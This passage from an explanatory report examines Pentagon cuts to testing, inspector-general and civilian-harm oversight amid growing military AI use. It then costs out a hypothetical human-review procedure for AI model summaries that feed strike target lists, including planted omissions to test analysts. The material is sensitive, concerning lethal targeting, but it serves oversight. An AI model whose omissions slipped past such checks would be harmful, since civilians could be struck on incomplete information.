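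Only one member of a ten-person team remained at Central Command, but the military refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign, ProPublica reports. Reviewers there may therefore have had somewhat more help than one person could provide.

President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies. The inspector general's office has continued to publish critical reports, including the one on civilian harm. Congress has resisted some of the cuts. It requires the department to request enough money for the test office to do its legal duties, and the Pentagon cannot formally close the civilian protection centre without congressional approval. But keeping the centre open does not guarantee that it has enough staff. Legislators also depend on information from the Pentagon, and by 31 July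 2026 the test office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website.

### Did the Pentagon weaken the checks?

Critics say that US defence cuts weakened oversight just as military AI use grew. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former defence officials said that cuts to the Pentagon's test office could speed up new weapons but risked removing independent oversight. Staff at the office told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Hegseth also cut the civilian-harm programme against senior officers' advice, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), which adds that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration.

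The Pentagon replies that slow procedures carry risks too. Hegseth wrote in his memo that the test office did redundant work beyond what the law requires, which made it harder for the department to get the best systems to troops quickly. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the reorganisation had let the office move much faster. On civilian harm, Under Secretary Elbridge Colby told the inspector general that the department was complying with the law on the protection centre, which still had full-time staff. He added that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities.

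This reply has some merit. A unit that waits a year for better software keeps using the old software, and if the anonymous accounts of the Minab school strike are right, people can die because of old information. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the lack of testing, agree that many of the barriers were overdue for removal.

However, the argument supports removing duplicate steps more than removing testers. The law still requires many tests, and fewer people will take longer to do them or do them less thoroughly. Kane and Chaudhry note that the department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, months after it had created a board to clear obstacles. Testing may therefore not have been the main cause of delay. The Joint Staff told the inspector general that hurrying its process for learning from past operations could reduce the quality of the lessons.

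The critics are right about capacity, because the Pentagon has far more AI users than in early 2025 and fewer people in several of the offices that check its work. Casualty figures are weaker evidence in this dispute. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged killing more than 150 civilians in 2025, but the number of US strikes also rose sharply, so the deaths do not show how much difference the staff cuts made.

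### A summary that feeds a target list

Suppose the headquarters in the warehouse case adopts these measures. It treats any summary that feeds a target list as high-risk, and it uses only model versions that have passed its omission tests. The model's page cites 20 of the 60 reports, leaving 40 uncited. The times in the table are rough guesses.

| Step | Minutes | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
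| Before opening the summary, an analyst lists the facts that would rule out the strike | 5 | A danger that nobody thinks of |
| The analyst opens the source for each claim on which the strike depends | 10 | A false report that the summary repeats accurately |
| A second analyst skims the 40 uncited reports | 20 | A detail dropped from a report that the summary does cite |
| The second analyst compares the newest image of the site with the target file | 5 | A change since that image |
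| A named officer confirms who read which originals, and signs | 5 | Pressure to sign anyway |

The second analyst would probably find the families, because the informant reported that people sleep in the building and the note is only two lines long. Comparing images addresses the apparent problem in Minab, where the target file was years out of date. The software logs each step, and an occasional planted omission tests whether analysts are still skimming carefully.

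The steps take 45 minutes of staff time per target. At roughly 350 strikes a day, close to the average pace of the Iran campaign, they would take about 260 hours a day, which would require about 26 people on ten-hour shifts. A thousand targets in one day would require 75 people, far more than a small targeting cell has.

A cell with only 15 minutes per target could still compare the images and spend the other ten minutes searching the uncited reports for any mention of people. It would no longer check individual claims, but omissions are the errors that later readers are least likely to notice.
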